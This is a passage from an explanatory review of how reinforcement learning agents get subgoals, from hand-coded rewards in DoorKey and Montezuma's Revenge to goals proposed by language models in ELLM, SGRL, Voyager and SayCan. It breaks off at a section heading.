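# Subgoals proposed by language models: does the designer's work disappear or move?

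## What does a designer tell an agent by choosing its subgoals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In many long tasks the reward arrives only at the end, and an agent that starts from random behaviour may never get that far. Designers have long helped by adding subgoals, which are intermediate states or achievements on the way to the larger goal. The agent receives them as instructions or earns extra reward for reaching them. Since 2022 many systems have taken their subgoals from a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text, and some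 of their builders present this as a way to do without human help. Judging that claim requires knowing what the human help consisted of, which a very small task can show.

### A key, a door and an exit

The task is DoorKey, from MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. A wall with one locked door divides a square room in two. The agent starts on the same side as the key, and the exit is a green square on the other side. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the exit or runs out of steps. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent earns nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door. Reaching the exit after t steps earns 1 − 0.9 · t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit, so faster successes earn somewhat more and failures earn zero. This reward is sparse because the agent gets it only after finishing the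 whole task, and the agent learns nothing from most attempts.

Suppose that an agent acting at random picks up the key in 1 episode in 100, opens the door in 1 in 100 of the episodes in which it has the key, and reaches the exit in 1 in 100 of those in which it has opened the door. It then does all three in one episode in a million. Over 100,000 episodes, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never receiving the reward. It can't learn from near misses either, because an episode in which it opens the door but doesn't reach the exit scores zero, the same as one in which it never picks up the key.

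Now suppose the designer adds a reward for getting the key and another for opening the door. These are intrinsic rewards, meaning that the agent's own training system generates them rather than the task. The agent first earns the key reward after 100 episodes on average. If it needs twenty such successes to fetch the key reliably, that takes about 2,000 episodes. From then on it has the key in practically every episode, and it can learn the door in another 2,000 and the exit in 2,000 more. The total is 6,000 episodes, compared with 20 million for twenty successes under the sparse reward. In general, n steps with a chance of p each take on the order of 1/pⁿ episodes without subgoals and n/p with them. The figures are invented, and real steps are seldom this independent, but even with quite different figures, the number of episodes would grow exponentially with n without subgoals and only linearly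 with them.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar saving that does not depend on luck. The paper analyses value iteration, which sweeps repeatedly over all the states and updates the value of each from the best state that one action can reach. A reward's influence therefore spreads one step per sweep. In the paper's example, a four-by-four grid, the start is 8 steps from the exit, and with a sparse reward the calculation needs 8 sweeps before the values can guide the agent from start to exit. With rewards at two states in between, it needs only 3, because the longest stretch between one reward and the next is 3 steps. The proof assumes that the agent can collect each intermediate reward only once per episode, as when it picks up a key and keeps it.

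They also trained agents on a small Pacman game. After 1,000 training episodes, an agent rewarded only for winning and losing won 0.6 per cent of its games. An agent that also got a point per food pellet won 78.0 per cent, but adding a further point for staying alive reduced this to 2.5 per cent. By 2,500 episodes, the first two agents won 96.0 and 98.4 per cent. The pellet reward therefore mainly made learning faster, in a game that an agent can sometimes win by accident. In the one-in-a-million room, that difference in speed determines whether the agent learns at all.

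### What the extra rewards contain

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) wrote such a version of the room, named DenseDoorKey, for their experiments in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*. The agent receives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the exit. Each move also adds 0.01 for every square it brings the agent closer to the next subgoal, and subtracts 0.01 for every square it takes the agent farther away. Rewarding subgoals is a common trick, as they say, and it puts a fair amount of information into a few lines of code.

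The designer's code specifies which events matter. The agent can do many things in that room, such as turn on the spot, follow the wall or visit every square once, and the designer has picked out two events as worth reaching on the way to the exit. The code also contains their order. The distance term uses the position of the next subgoal, so the program has to store the sequence of key, door and exit and track the agent's progress through it. The lump sums depend less on the designer to set the order, because the lock enforces it. Finally, the program has to recognise each event. In a simulator that takes a line or two of code, since the simulator already stores whether the agent is carrying the key, but a robot with a camera has no such variable to read.

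All of this is designer knowledge, which is what the people who build an agent know about its task and put into the system. It doesn't include the agent's movements. In DenseDoorKey, for example, the agent has to find out by itself which way to turn in front of the door.

An agent that has learned to fetch the key has acquired a skill, a reusable policy or program that carries out one short task. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that divide long tasks into such pieces, uses a formal version called an option, written ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states where the skill may start, π is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and β gives the probability that it stops in a given state. For fetching the key, the set I could include every square on the near side of the wall, and β would be 0 until the agent holds the key and 1 from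 then on. Whoever names the subgoal has in effect written β and supplied a reward from which the agent can learn π. Some robot systems add an affordance function, which estimates the probability that a skill will succeed if it starts in the present state. The order in which an agent is given tasks to learn is its curriculum, which here would be the key first and then the door.

Klissarov and colleagues write that a human expert's division of a task can make learning much easier, but one that fits the environment badly can slow the agent down or rule out the best behaviour. In their example, a ready-made skill for opening doors spares the agent a lot of learning about motor control, but fails on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

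### The objects in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known key-and-door task in the field comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game in which an explorer climbs through rooms full of ladders and traps. In the first room, the player must go down the ladders on the right and across to a key, which earns 100 points, then get back up to a door, which earns 300. The deep Q-network (DQN), a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action from screen images, had surpassed human players on many Atari games but scored 0 on this one. The best comparable system at the time averaged 4.16.

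Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tackled the game with h-DQN, a system of two networks. The upper network, the meta-controller, takes the screen as input and picks an object as the current goal. The lower network, the controller, picks the joystick actions based on the last four screen images and a mask marking the chosen object's location. A third component, the internal critic, checks whether the explorer has reached the object and, if so, gives the controller an intrinsic reward. The meta-controller learns from the game's own points.

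The objects came from a custom detector rather than from learning. Kulkarni and colleagues built it to propose candidates because finding objects in images without human labels was an unsolved problem. The goals in their results include the key, the doors and particular ladders. They also wrote the critic's test, which in these experiments used one relation, "reaches", between the explorer and an object. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the subgoals of h-DQN as target locations defined "by manual design".

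The designers told the agent which things were worth reaching and how to recognise an arrival, but it had to learn the order from the score. For the first 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller chose goals at random while the controller practised reaching them. Both then learned together for a further 2 million steps, and the agent came to earn around 400 points per episode from the key and the door combined. In one test run, the meta-controller chose the key first, and the explorer ran into a skull and died. On the next attempt, it chose the bottom-right ladder, then the key, then the top-right door.

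*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) used the same room to test an agent whose subgoals a person had also put in order. The human expert named four: the bottom of the right-hand stair, the key, the stair again, and the door. Completing them takes more than 200 actions even with perfect play. The agent mastered the first three quickly and had most trouble with the door. h-DQN did far worse, apparently because it kept choosing unhelpful subgoals and filling its memory with useless experience. This suggests that the order, which h-DQN was not given, is valuable information. It does not overturn the 2016 result, because the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the rival method, and the experiment closed off a shortcut in which the explorer takes the key and then dies to get back to the start.

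Le and colleagues are also unusually exact about what the human contributes. The expert provides the sequence once, "together with simple subgoal detectors", and has to understand what the game is about but doesn't need to be able to play it.

Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and Kaplanis (2017) wrote in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that subgoals "are normally handcrafted for specific tasks", and they proposed a more generic kind. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) took its first subgoals for *Montezuma's Revenge* from edges in the image, assuming that edges suggest objects and that objects are good places to go. This assumption is still designer knowledge, but unlike a list of ladders, it carries over to other games.

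### Why text contains keys and doors

People playing *Montezuma's Revenge* for the first time don't need a list of objects. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that they already know that keys open doors and ladders are for climbing, and explore accordingly. The paper cites experiments in which players explored much less well after researchers removed such meaningful cues from a game. These expectations are a prior, which is what a person or model treats as likely or sensible before any experience of the environment.

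A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The user supplies a prompt, and the model continues it word by word with text that its training has made probable. Nobody has to enter facts about keys, because novels, game guides and repair manuals all mention keys shortly before locks and doors, and a model has to learn that connection to predict such text well. So if the prompt describes a room with a key on the floor and a locked door and asks what to do next, "pick up the key" is a likely continuation. But the same text contains little about the rules of this particular room. In the version of the grid that *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses, the agent picks up the key by stepping on its square, but has to face the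 door and select a "use" action to unlock it.

### Three parts of the burden, and two claims about it

The specification burden is the work of stating which goals count, in what terms the agent perceives them, and when it has reached them. A language model can take over one of these three parts while people continue to do the others.

Part of what a designer tells an agent is which goals to pursue and in what order. A programmer made that choice in DenseDoorKey, and in h-DQN a programmer fixed the candidate goals. A designer can also state the choice in a sentence. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026), which combines language models with behaviour trees (branching plans made of checks and actions), specifies the DoorKey task as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal".

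The designer also chooses how the world is described to whatever picks the goals or actions. The agent in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* sees a five-by-five patch of squares in front of it, the direction it is facing, and whether it has the key. Without the last item, standing at the locked door with the key would look the same as standing there without it. A language model that works only on text needs a description in words, so many systems use a captioner, a program or model that turns observations or actions into text. Whoever writes the captioner decides whether that text mentions the key.

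The remaining part is the success detector, which determines whether the agent has reached a subgoal. It may be code, a similarity score, another model or a person. The internal critic of h-DQN is one example, and *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* pairs its sentence with another, a function that checks whether the agent is on the goal square.

Some researchers claim that language models remove this burden. Du and colleagues write that their method ELLM, which rewards an agent for achieving goals suggested by a language model, guides the agent towards useful behaviour "without requiring a human in the loop". *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that explores the building game Minecraft and acquires skills "without human intervention". According to Du and colleagues, most earlier methods of this family relied on hand-written definitions of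 the possible goals and of the reward for reaching them, and they want to reduce the need for both. In Voyager, the language model GPT-4 proposes the tasks and a second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed them, so nobody has to program a check for each new task.

The opposing claim is that the designer's work moves into the model and the software around it. On this view, people still specify the goals, but many did so unknowingly when they wrote the texts from which the model learned about keys and doors. Programmers do the rest when they write the prompt, the captioner and the success test.

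In the first claim, "without a human in the loop" can describe how a system runs or how people built it. h-DQN fits the first reading, since nobody intervened in the 4.3 million steps it took to learn the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its designers had done their part in advance. Only the second reading conflicts with the claim that the burden moves. If the burden has gone, a working system taken to an unfamiliar task should come up with suitable goals, descriptions and tests without anyone writing new ones by hand. If it has moved, either a programmer will have to supply some of them or the model's training text must already have covered something similar.

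## How does an agent learn from goals that a language model suggests?

In DenseDoorKey, a programmer chose the bonuses, knowing that the agent would need the key before the door. ELLM, short for Exploring with LLMs, gives an agent similar bonuses, but a language model picks the goals while the agent plays. Du and colleagues wanted these goals to be varied, to make sense to a person (drinking water rather than walking into lava) and to fit the agent's current situation, so that the model suggests chopping a tree only when one is in view. They used ELLM for pretraining, a first phase in which the agent learns only from the bonuses, without any reward from the task itself.

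### One step of ELLM

At each step, the state captioner lists the objects in view, the contents of the inventory and any problem such as hunger. The program puts this text and a list of available actions into a prompt, and the language model returns several goals, each a short phrase such as "chop tree". The program deletes the goals the agent has already achieved in the same episode. The agent then acts, and a transition captioner describes the agent's action in a phrase. If that phrase is close enough in meaning to one of the remaining goals, the agent earns a reward.

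To measure closeness, ELLM uses SentenceBERT, a smaller language model that converts a phrase into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the phrases have little in common. The reward is

R(o, a, o′) = max(s₁, …, s_k) if this maximum is greater than T, and 0 otherwise,

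where sᵢ = E(c) · E(gᵢ) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(gᵢ)‖).

The observations before and after the action a are o and o′. The transition captioner produces the caption c from these. The goals that remain after the deletion are g₁ to g_k. E turns a phrase into its vector, the dot denotes the dot product, and the double bars give a vector's length. So sᵢ is the similarity between the caption and goal i, and T is a threshold that the designers choose.

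Suppose the agent stands in front of a tree, with a cow and some grass nearby, and the model suggests "attack cow", "chop tree" and "eat plant". The agent has already attacked a cow in this episode, so the program drops that goal. The agent chops the tree, and the caption reads "chop tree". The caption has a similarity of 1 to the goal "chop tree", because the phrases are identical, and 0.3 to "eat plant". With the threshold T at 0.9, the agent earns a reward of 1. If it had chopped the grass, the caption "chop grass" might have had a similarity of 0.7 to "chop tree", and the agent would have earned nothing. With T at 0.6, it would have earned 0.7 for chopping the wrong thing. These similarities and thresholds are invented, except the 1 for identical phrases.

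The agent's own network, which Du and colleagues trained with a version of DQN, does the learning, and the language model does not change. After the reward, the network predicts a higher value for chopping in front of a tree, and then for the moves that lead up to a tree. The agent learns to walk to trees even though walking itself is not rewarded. One version of the agent also received the suggested goals as an input, but it explored no better during pretraining, perhaps because the goals are easy to infer from the scene.

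Du and colleagues estimate that querying a large model at every step of a 5-million-step run would have taken 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars, so they stored the model's answers and reused them across runs.

### Open-ended and yes-or-no questions

ELLM can prompt a language model for goals in two ways. In one, used in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the prompt ends with the question "What do you do?", and whatever phrases the model writes become the goals. The model can therefore name a goal nobody has listed, including one the game doesn't allow.

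In Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies a house, the program first lists every pairing of an object in view with a receptacle, such as a vase and a kitchen sink. It then asks the model, one pairing at a time, whether the robot should store the object there. The program accepts the goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". This method works only where a program can list all the candidates, so someone has to decide beforehand that goals have the form "this object in that place". The advantages are that no goal falls outside the list and each answer is easy to store and reuse.

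### What the agents learned in Crafter

Crafter records 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and many of them depend on others. The original game has 17 actions, including "do", which attacks when the agent faces a zombie and eats when it faces a plant. Du and colleagues considered this too much help from the game's designers. They replaced "do" with verb-noun pairs, which raised the number of actions to 260. The change makes exploration harder for every method, but it also favours ELLM, because many of the new actions are absurd, such as drinking a skeleton, and common sense can rule them out.

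In pretraining runs with five random seeds per method, ELLM agents learned to unlock about 6 different achievements per episode. An oracle, which had the list of valid goals and an exact test for each, reached 9. Three methods that reward novelty all stayed below 3. APT rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has seen, and RND rewards it for reaching states that a network trained alongside it predicts badly. Novelty rewards it once per episode for each goal that the verbs and nouns can express, sensible or not.

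Novelty and the oracle both reward the agent for reaching goals, use exact tests to check them, and reward each goal only once per episode. But for the oracle, someone has already removed the goals that make no sense or don't fit the situation. Knowing which goals to remove added more than 6 achievements per episode, and ELLM recovered roughly half of that gain without a list of the suitable goals.

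The suggestions themselves were of mixed quality. Du and colleagues sorted the goals that the model suggested, and separately those for which the agent earned a reward:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Ignores the context | mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Ignores common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
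| Impossible in the game | place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals and most goals that ignored the context did no direct harm because the agent could never collect a reward for them. But the agent could earn rewards for goals that ignored common sense, because the program counted a goal as achieved when the agent tried the action in front of the right object. For example, it could earn one by trying to mine the grass in front of it. Such goals made up about a sixth of the suggestions but a third of the rewards. They probably did limited damage because the agent could earn the reward for each one only once per episode.

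In a preliminary test with a different prompt, the share of good suggestions fell to 34.1 per cent, and 54.8 per cent of the rewarded goals went against common sense, but pretraining went about as well as before. The share of sensible suggestions is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will explore.

Du and colleagues then checked whether pretraining helped with seven specific tasks, such as attacking a cow or making a wood sword. Training the same network further on the new task worked badly because the agent tended to forget what it had learned. A new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the pretrained one did better. The ELLM agents that received goals as an input did best on average, although results varied widely between tasks and seeds.

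At this stage, however, the subgoals came from humans again, because the researchers gave those agents the sequence of subgoals that each task required. One task was to mine stone, which requires a wood pickaxe, and the model never suggested making one. Every pretraining method failed when the only reward came at the end, so the researchers rewarded each subtask, much as the programmer of DenseDoorKey did.

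### Tidying a room in Housekeep

The Housekeep experiments used four tasks, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The agent had only low-level actions, such as moving forward, turning, and picking up or placing an object. It earned ELLM's bonus for picking up an object that the language model had classified as misplaced, and for putting it in a place the model had classified as suitable. Success meant putting objects where the benchmark's makers wanted them, based on crowdsourced judgments of where they belonged.

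The model rejected between 87.6 and 94.0 per cent of the wrong placements in each task. It accepted 85.7 and 87.5 per cent of the correct ones in the first two tasks, but only 50 and 66.7 per cent in the other two. Since each object has few correct places, one mistaken "No" can remove most of the useful goals. Pretraining success was also much higher in the first two tasks. ELLM beat the novelty methods in three of the four. Four tasks are too few to measure how accuracy affects learning, particularly as the rooms and objects also differed, but one would expect more success where the model accepts more of the correct placements.

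Some of the errors are debatable. The model accepted the living-room table as a place for the vase and rejected the living-room cabinet as a place for a pan, while the benchmark's answers were the opposite. Du and colleagues attribute such cases to disagreement among the people who supplied the answers. They chose this environment because it rewards common sense, so the results show what ELLM can do under favourable conditions.

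These 2023 results came from Codex in Crafter and text-davinci-002 in Housekeep. Much stronger models have since superseded both. Du and colleagues had already found that smaller models gave worse suggestions, so the error rates above describe Codex and text-davinci-002 rather than the method.

### A program that sets the goals

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system, SGRL, which also uses suggested goals but doesn't call the language model for each one. Before training starts, the language model DeepSeek-R1 designs a Python program, completes it, then reviews and corrects it. During play, this program reads the text description of the scene and returns three goals, each with a priority weight. Every 2 million steps, the model adjusts only the priority weights, based on the agent's progress.

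The goals also affect the agent differently. In ELLM, they determine its reward. Qi and colleagues define no bonus for reaching a goal, and the agent learns from the game's own reward. It receives the goals and their weights as extra input, and the goals also restrict its actions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, selects which of the game's 17 actions are relevant to a goal. For mining iron, these are the four moves and "do". A mask then blocks actions that aren't relevant to any current goal. The mask has no effect at the start, becomes strict over the first 40 per cent of training, then loosens, and is gone for the last fifth.

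They tested SGRL with five seeds in Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that uses no language model, with ELLM, and with AdaRefiner, which resembles ELLM but refines its prompts using feedback from the agent. The score in the table below is the geometric mean of the success rates on all 22 achievements, with 1 added to each percentage before taking the mean and subtracted from the result. This gives more weight to rare achievements, so going from 0 to 1 per cent on one of them raises the score about sixty times as much as going from 90 to 91. Depth is the length of the chain of prerequisites behind the hardest achievement the agent unlocked, and a depth of 8 means it collected a diamond.

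| Results after 5 million steps | Score | Game reward | Depth | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 13.0 | 8 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 12.3 | 7 | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 12.2 | 6 | 90 |
| PPO | 24.8% | 11.9 | 6 | 13,530 |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | 8 | – |

SGRL agents collected their first diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and none of the other methods got one within 5 million. After 10 million steps, SGRL scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 40.0 without the mask and 35.3 without the priorities. Without priorities, the program didn't set the diamond as a goal until after 9 million steps. A mask that stayed strict did slightly better than the adjustable one at 5 million steps but worse at 10 million (38.5 per cent), which suggests that an agent can follow the model's advice for too long.

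The comparison is less clear than the table suggests. To save time and money, Qi and colleagues ran ELLM with new goals requested from the model only every 200 steps, while the original algorithm does so at every step. At the speeds in the table, SGRL takes about 45 minutes to play its 5 million steps, long enough for plain PPO to play about 37 million. SGRL is therefore ahead per step of play, which matters most where steps are hard to collect, as they are on a real robot.

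The prompts also contain far more information than ELLM's. Du and colleagues told their model which verbs it could use and what the agent saw. Qi and colleagues supplied the items, the tools and materials that each step requires, and the names of all 22 achievements. They also asked for a program with a crafting tree and a check on survival needs. The model still had to turn this into working code with sensible priorities, but it did not have to guess that diamonds matter in this game. Part of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the new design.

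### What later systems changed

In a follow-up, *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to set the goals. They let agents play Craftax-Classic for 90 million steps under goal programs written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7. From the recordings they made 2 million examples, each pairing the goals a program had set in a scene with a worse alternative, such as goals from an earlier or later moment. They used these examples to fine-tune the model, which has 8 billion parameters and takes the screen image and a text description as input. Agents guided by it had the highest success rate of all the methods on 15 achievements and the second highest on the other 7.

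Nobody labelled the examples by hand, but the small model learns to prefer goals that came from SGRL-style programs. For a third of the play, the researchers also started the agent with an iron pickaxe, because it otherwise almost never saw a diamond. The first models they fine-tuned could tell the better goals from the worse ones almost every time, but the agents those models guided improved little, possibly because the worse goals were too easy to spot.

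*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) gradually reduces the language model's influence during training. The agent has a memory that stores the suggested subgoals, short sequences of actions that lead to them, and its own best attempts. PPO normally adjusts an agent according to the advantage A, an estimate of how much better an action is than the average action in that state. MIRA replaces A with ηA + ξU, where U is high when the agent's behaviour resembles a stored sequence for a relevant subgoal. Over training, the weight η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0. A bad suggestion can therefore slow the agent down at first, but by the end the agent learns only from the task's own reward.

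MIRA was tested in small grid worlds, including DoorKey, where it succeeded about twice as often as an agent that chose among ready-made skills. In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, MIRA queried the language model about 30 times per run. Another method, which queried the model throughout training, used more than 500 queries. It learned faster than MIRA early on but ended with a similar return.

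People can write the goals themselves and use a language model to identify the connections between them. For *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) wrote 256 goals for the game Craftax. Before training, a language model judged which goals would make others easier to learn. During training, the system favoured goals that the model had linked to the target and on which the agent's performance was changing. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at placing a furnace and 44 per cent of attempts at reaching the dungeon. Without the model's judgements, the figures were 0 and 2 per cent, and agents that practised only the target never succeeded.

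All these systems treat reaching a subgoal as progress, but an agent can reach one in a way that makes it less likely to finish the task. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, gives a numerical example. Suppose one way of completing a subgoal works 90 per cent of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it goes on to finish the task only 20 per cent of the time. The agent's overall chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. Another way works only 80 per cent of the time but leaves the agent well supplied, with a 50 per cent chance of finishing, so its overall chance is 40 per cent. ELLM would give the same bonus for completing the subgoal either way.

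Gallego used coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which write and revise the program that plays the game. They could read the game's source code, so they didn't have to rely on what their training text said about it. When they saw only the results of whole episodes, their programs reached the last of the nine floors in 0.29 per cent of 2,048 test worlds. This rose in stages to 50.49 per cent after Gallego had the agents test changes from saved points in the game, judge them by later success, and organise the program around goals that could span several floors. In a control run at an intermediate stage, he left out the goal framework. The coding agent still divided the work floor by floor, and its program reached the last floor in 21.78 per cent of worlds, compared with 28.08 per cent with the framework.

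## How does a language model choose the next task or step for an agent?

ELLM rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests, and over millions of steps the agent learns to reach them. A program can also use a suggestion directly as an instruction for what to do next. No reward then depends on the suggestion, but the agent needs skills to carry it out. Voyager and SayCan are two influential early examples. In Voyager, which plays Minecraft, the language model makes up each task and writes the code for it. In SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, the model only ranks skills that the robot already has. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both systems, but robots and game agents from 2025 and 2026 still divide the work in a similar way.

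### One pass through Voyager's loop

Minecraft has no fixed ending. Players explore a large world made of blocks, gather materials and craft them into better tools, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write programs that control the character through ready-made commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item, and then ran those programs. They did not train a network to play the game.

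Voyager starts each pass by prompting GPT-4 for a task. The prompt lists what the character carries and wears, its health, hunger and position, the time of day, the terrain, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the tasks completed or failed so far. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds questions about the situation and answers them. Standing instructions set the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible", and GPT-4 replies with a task that should suit the character's situation. In a desert, for example, that might be harvesting sand or cactus rather than mining iron.

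Suppose the task is to craft a stone shovel. GPT-3.5 first suggests roughly how to do it. The program turns this suggestion, together with feedback from the game, into an embedding, a vector like those ELLM uses to compare phrases. Every skill in Voyager's library also has an embedding, and the program copies the five skills with the closest embeddings into the next prompt. GPT-4 then writes a function that should produce the shovel and can build on those five skills.

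The first version may well fail. In one of the paper's examples, the game reports that the character can't make a stone shovel because it needs two more sticks, and can't make sticks because it needs two more planks. GPT-4 revises the function to get the planks first. In another, GPT-4 tries to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After the error message, it rewrites the function to make a wooden axe out of acacia planks.

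A second instance of GPT-4 receives the task and the character's state, and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, this instance writes advice for the next version of the function. If the function still doesn't work after four rounds, Voyager prompts GPT-4 for a different task, though GPT-4 can propose the failed one again later.

Once the second instance accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function, and Voyager stores the function under the embedding of that description. Later functions can then make a stone shovel by calling this function in a single line. The verdict only determines whether Voyager keeps the code and moves on. It is not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, because no network changes in response to it.

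### What Voyager made, and how quickly

Wang and colleagues measured progress in prompting iterations, the rounds in which the model writes or revises code. Within 160 iterations, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general methods for making a language model plan and act. The table shows how many iterations each system needed, on average over three runs, to make its first tool of each kind.

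| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run only) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

The figure for diamond comes from a single run, since Voyager failed to make a diamond tool in the other two. The methods Voyager was compared with were also weak. No language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three methods designed for text tasks. AutoGPT had no skill library, no second model to check its work and no curriculum, so we can't tell from its slow progress which of these mattered. Voyager's ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, are better evidence that the choice of tasks mattered.

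Voyager was also tested in a new world, with an empty inventory, on four items it had not practised making: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 split each request into subgoals. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 20 iterations on average. Without its library of stored skills, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but needed about 30, so the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 when it could use Voyager's library.

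When GPT-4 chose the tasks, the version without a library never made a diamond tool in 160 iterations. When the researchers asked for a diamond pickaxe, it made one in two of three attempts, with a limit of 50 iterations. The paper doesn't compare these results, and with so few runs the difference could be chance, but it suggests that part of the difficulty was in deciding to pursue diamonds at all.

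The version of GPT-4 available at the time accepted only text, so it could not see the game. To build a house or a portal, Voyager needed a person to either look at the half-finished structure and criticise it or break the job into smaller steps.

### How SayCan scores the next step

A robot handling a full glass can't try four versions of a program, because the first mistake could spill it. SayCan, the system in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), gives the language model much less freedom. The system starts with a person's request, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model that answers freely might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if there is none in the kitchen or the robot can't operate one. SayCan therefore has the model score a fixed list of skills, each with a short text label such as "find a sponge", rather than write the steps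 itself.

The prompt is written as a conversation in which the robot explains, step by step, what it would do. For each label, the program computes the probability that the model would continue the robot's answer with exactly those words. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the label's words, each given the words before it. A label that makes sense as the next step gets a higher probability than one that doesn't.

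The language model can't access the camera, so its score is the same whether or not a sponge is in front of the robot. The affordance function supplies this information. Ahn and colleagues trained it through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot carried out the skill and 0 if it didn't. People watched videos of the attempts, and an attempt counted as a success if two out of three of them agreed that it had succeeded. The average reward that a skill earns from a given state is therefore its probability of success. When an apple is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a high value, and in an empty part of the room no picking-up skill does.

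SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

p(c_i | i, s, ℓ_π) ∝ p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i)

Here i is the person's instruction, s the present state, π a skill and ℓ_π its label. The event c_π occurs when the skill succeeds, and c_i occurs when the skill makes progress towards carrying out the instruction. The affordance function gives the first factor on the right, and the language model gives the second. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and proportionality is enough to rank the skills.

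The product follows from an assumption about failure. A skill can make progress by succeeding or in spite of failing, so in full,

P(progress) = P(success) · P(progress if it succeeds) + P(failure) · P(progress if it fails).

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the second term is zero. They also treat the language model's score for the label as the probability of progress if the skill succeeds. This leaves the product above.

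Suppose the robot is standing at a table with a spill on it, and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, three of its skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model | Affordance function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model gives the highest score to picking up the sponge, but the robot almost certainly can't do that from where it is. Going to the trash can is the easiest of the three but has little to do with the request, so SayCan picks "find a sponge". After the robot looks for one, the program adds "find a sponge" to the robot's answer and scores all the skills again. With a sponge now in view, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and SayCan would pick that skill. The process repeats until SayCan selects "done".

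The formula gives all failures the same weight. Knocking over a full glass while trying to pick it up counts the same as closing the gripper on nothing. The formula can also rank an easy skill of little use above a useful one that is hard. A skill that scores 0.50 for usefulness and 0.20 for success has a product of 0.10, which is lower than the 0.12 of a skill that scores 0.12 and 1.00. Like ELLM's bonus, the product also ignores the state the agent will be in for later steps.

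The program adds the skill's label to the robot's answer whether or not the skill worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the next prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and only the affordance function, which takes the new camera image as input, can indicate that something is wrong. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan doesn't easily recover when a skill fails despite a high predicted chance of success.

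### SayCan in the kitchen

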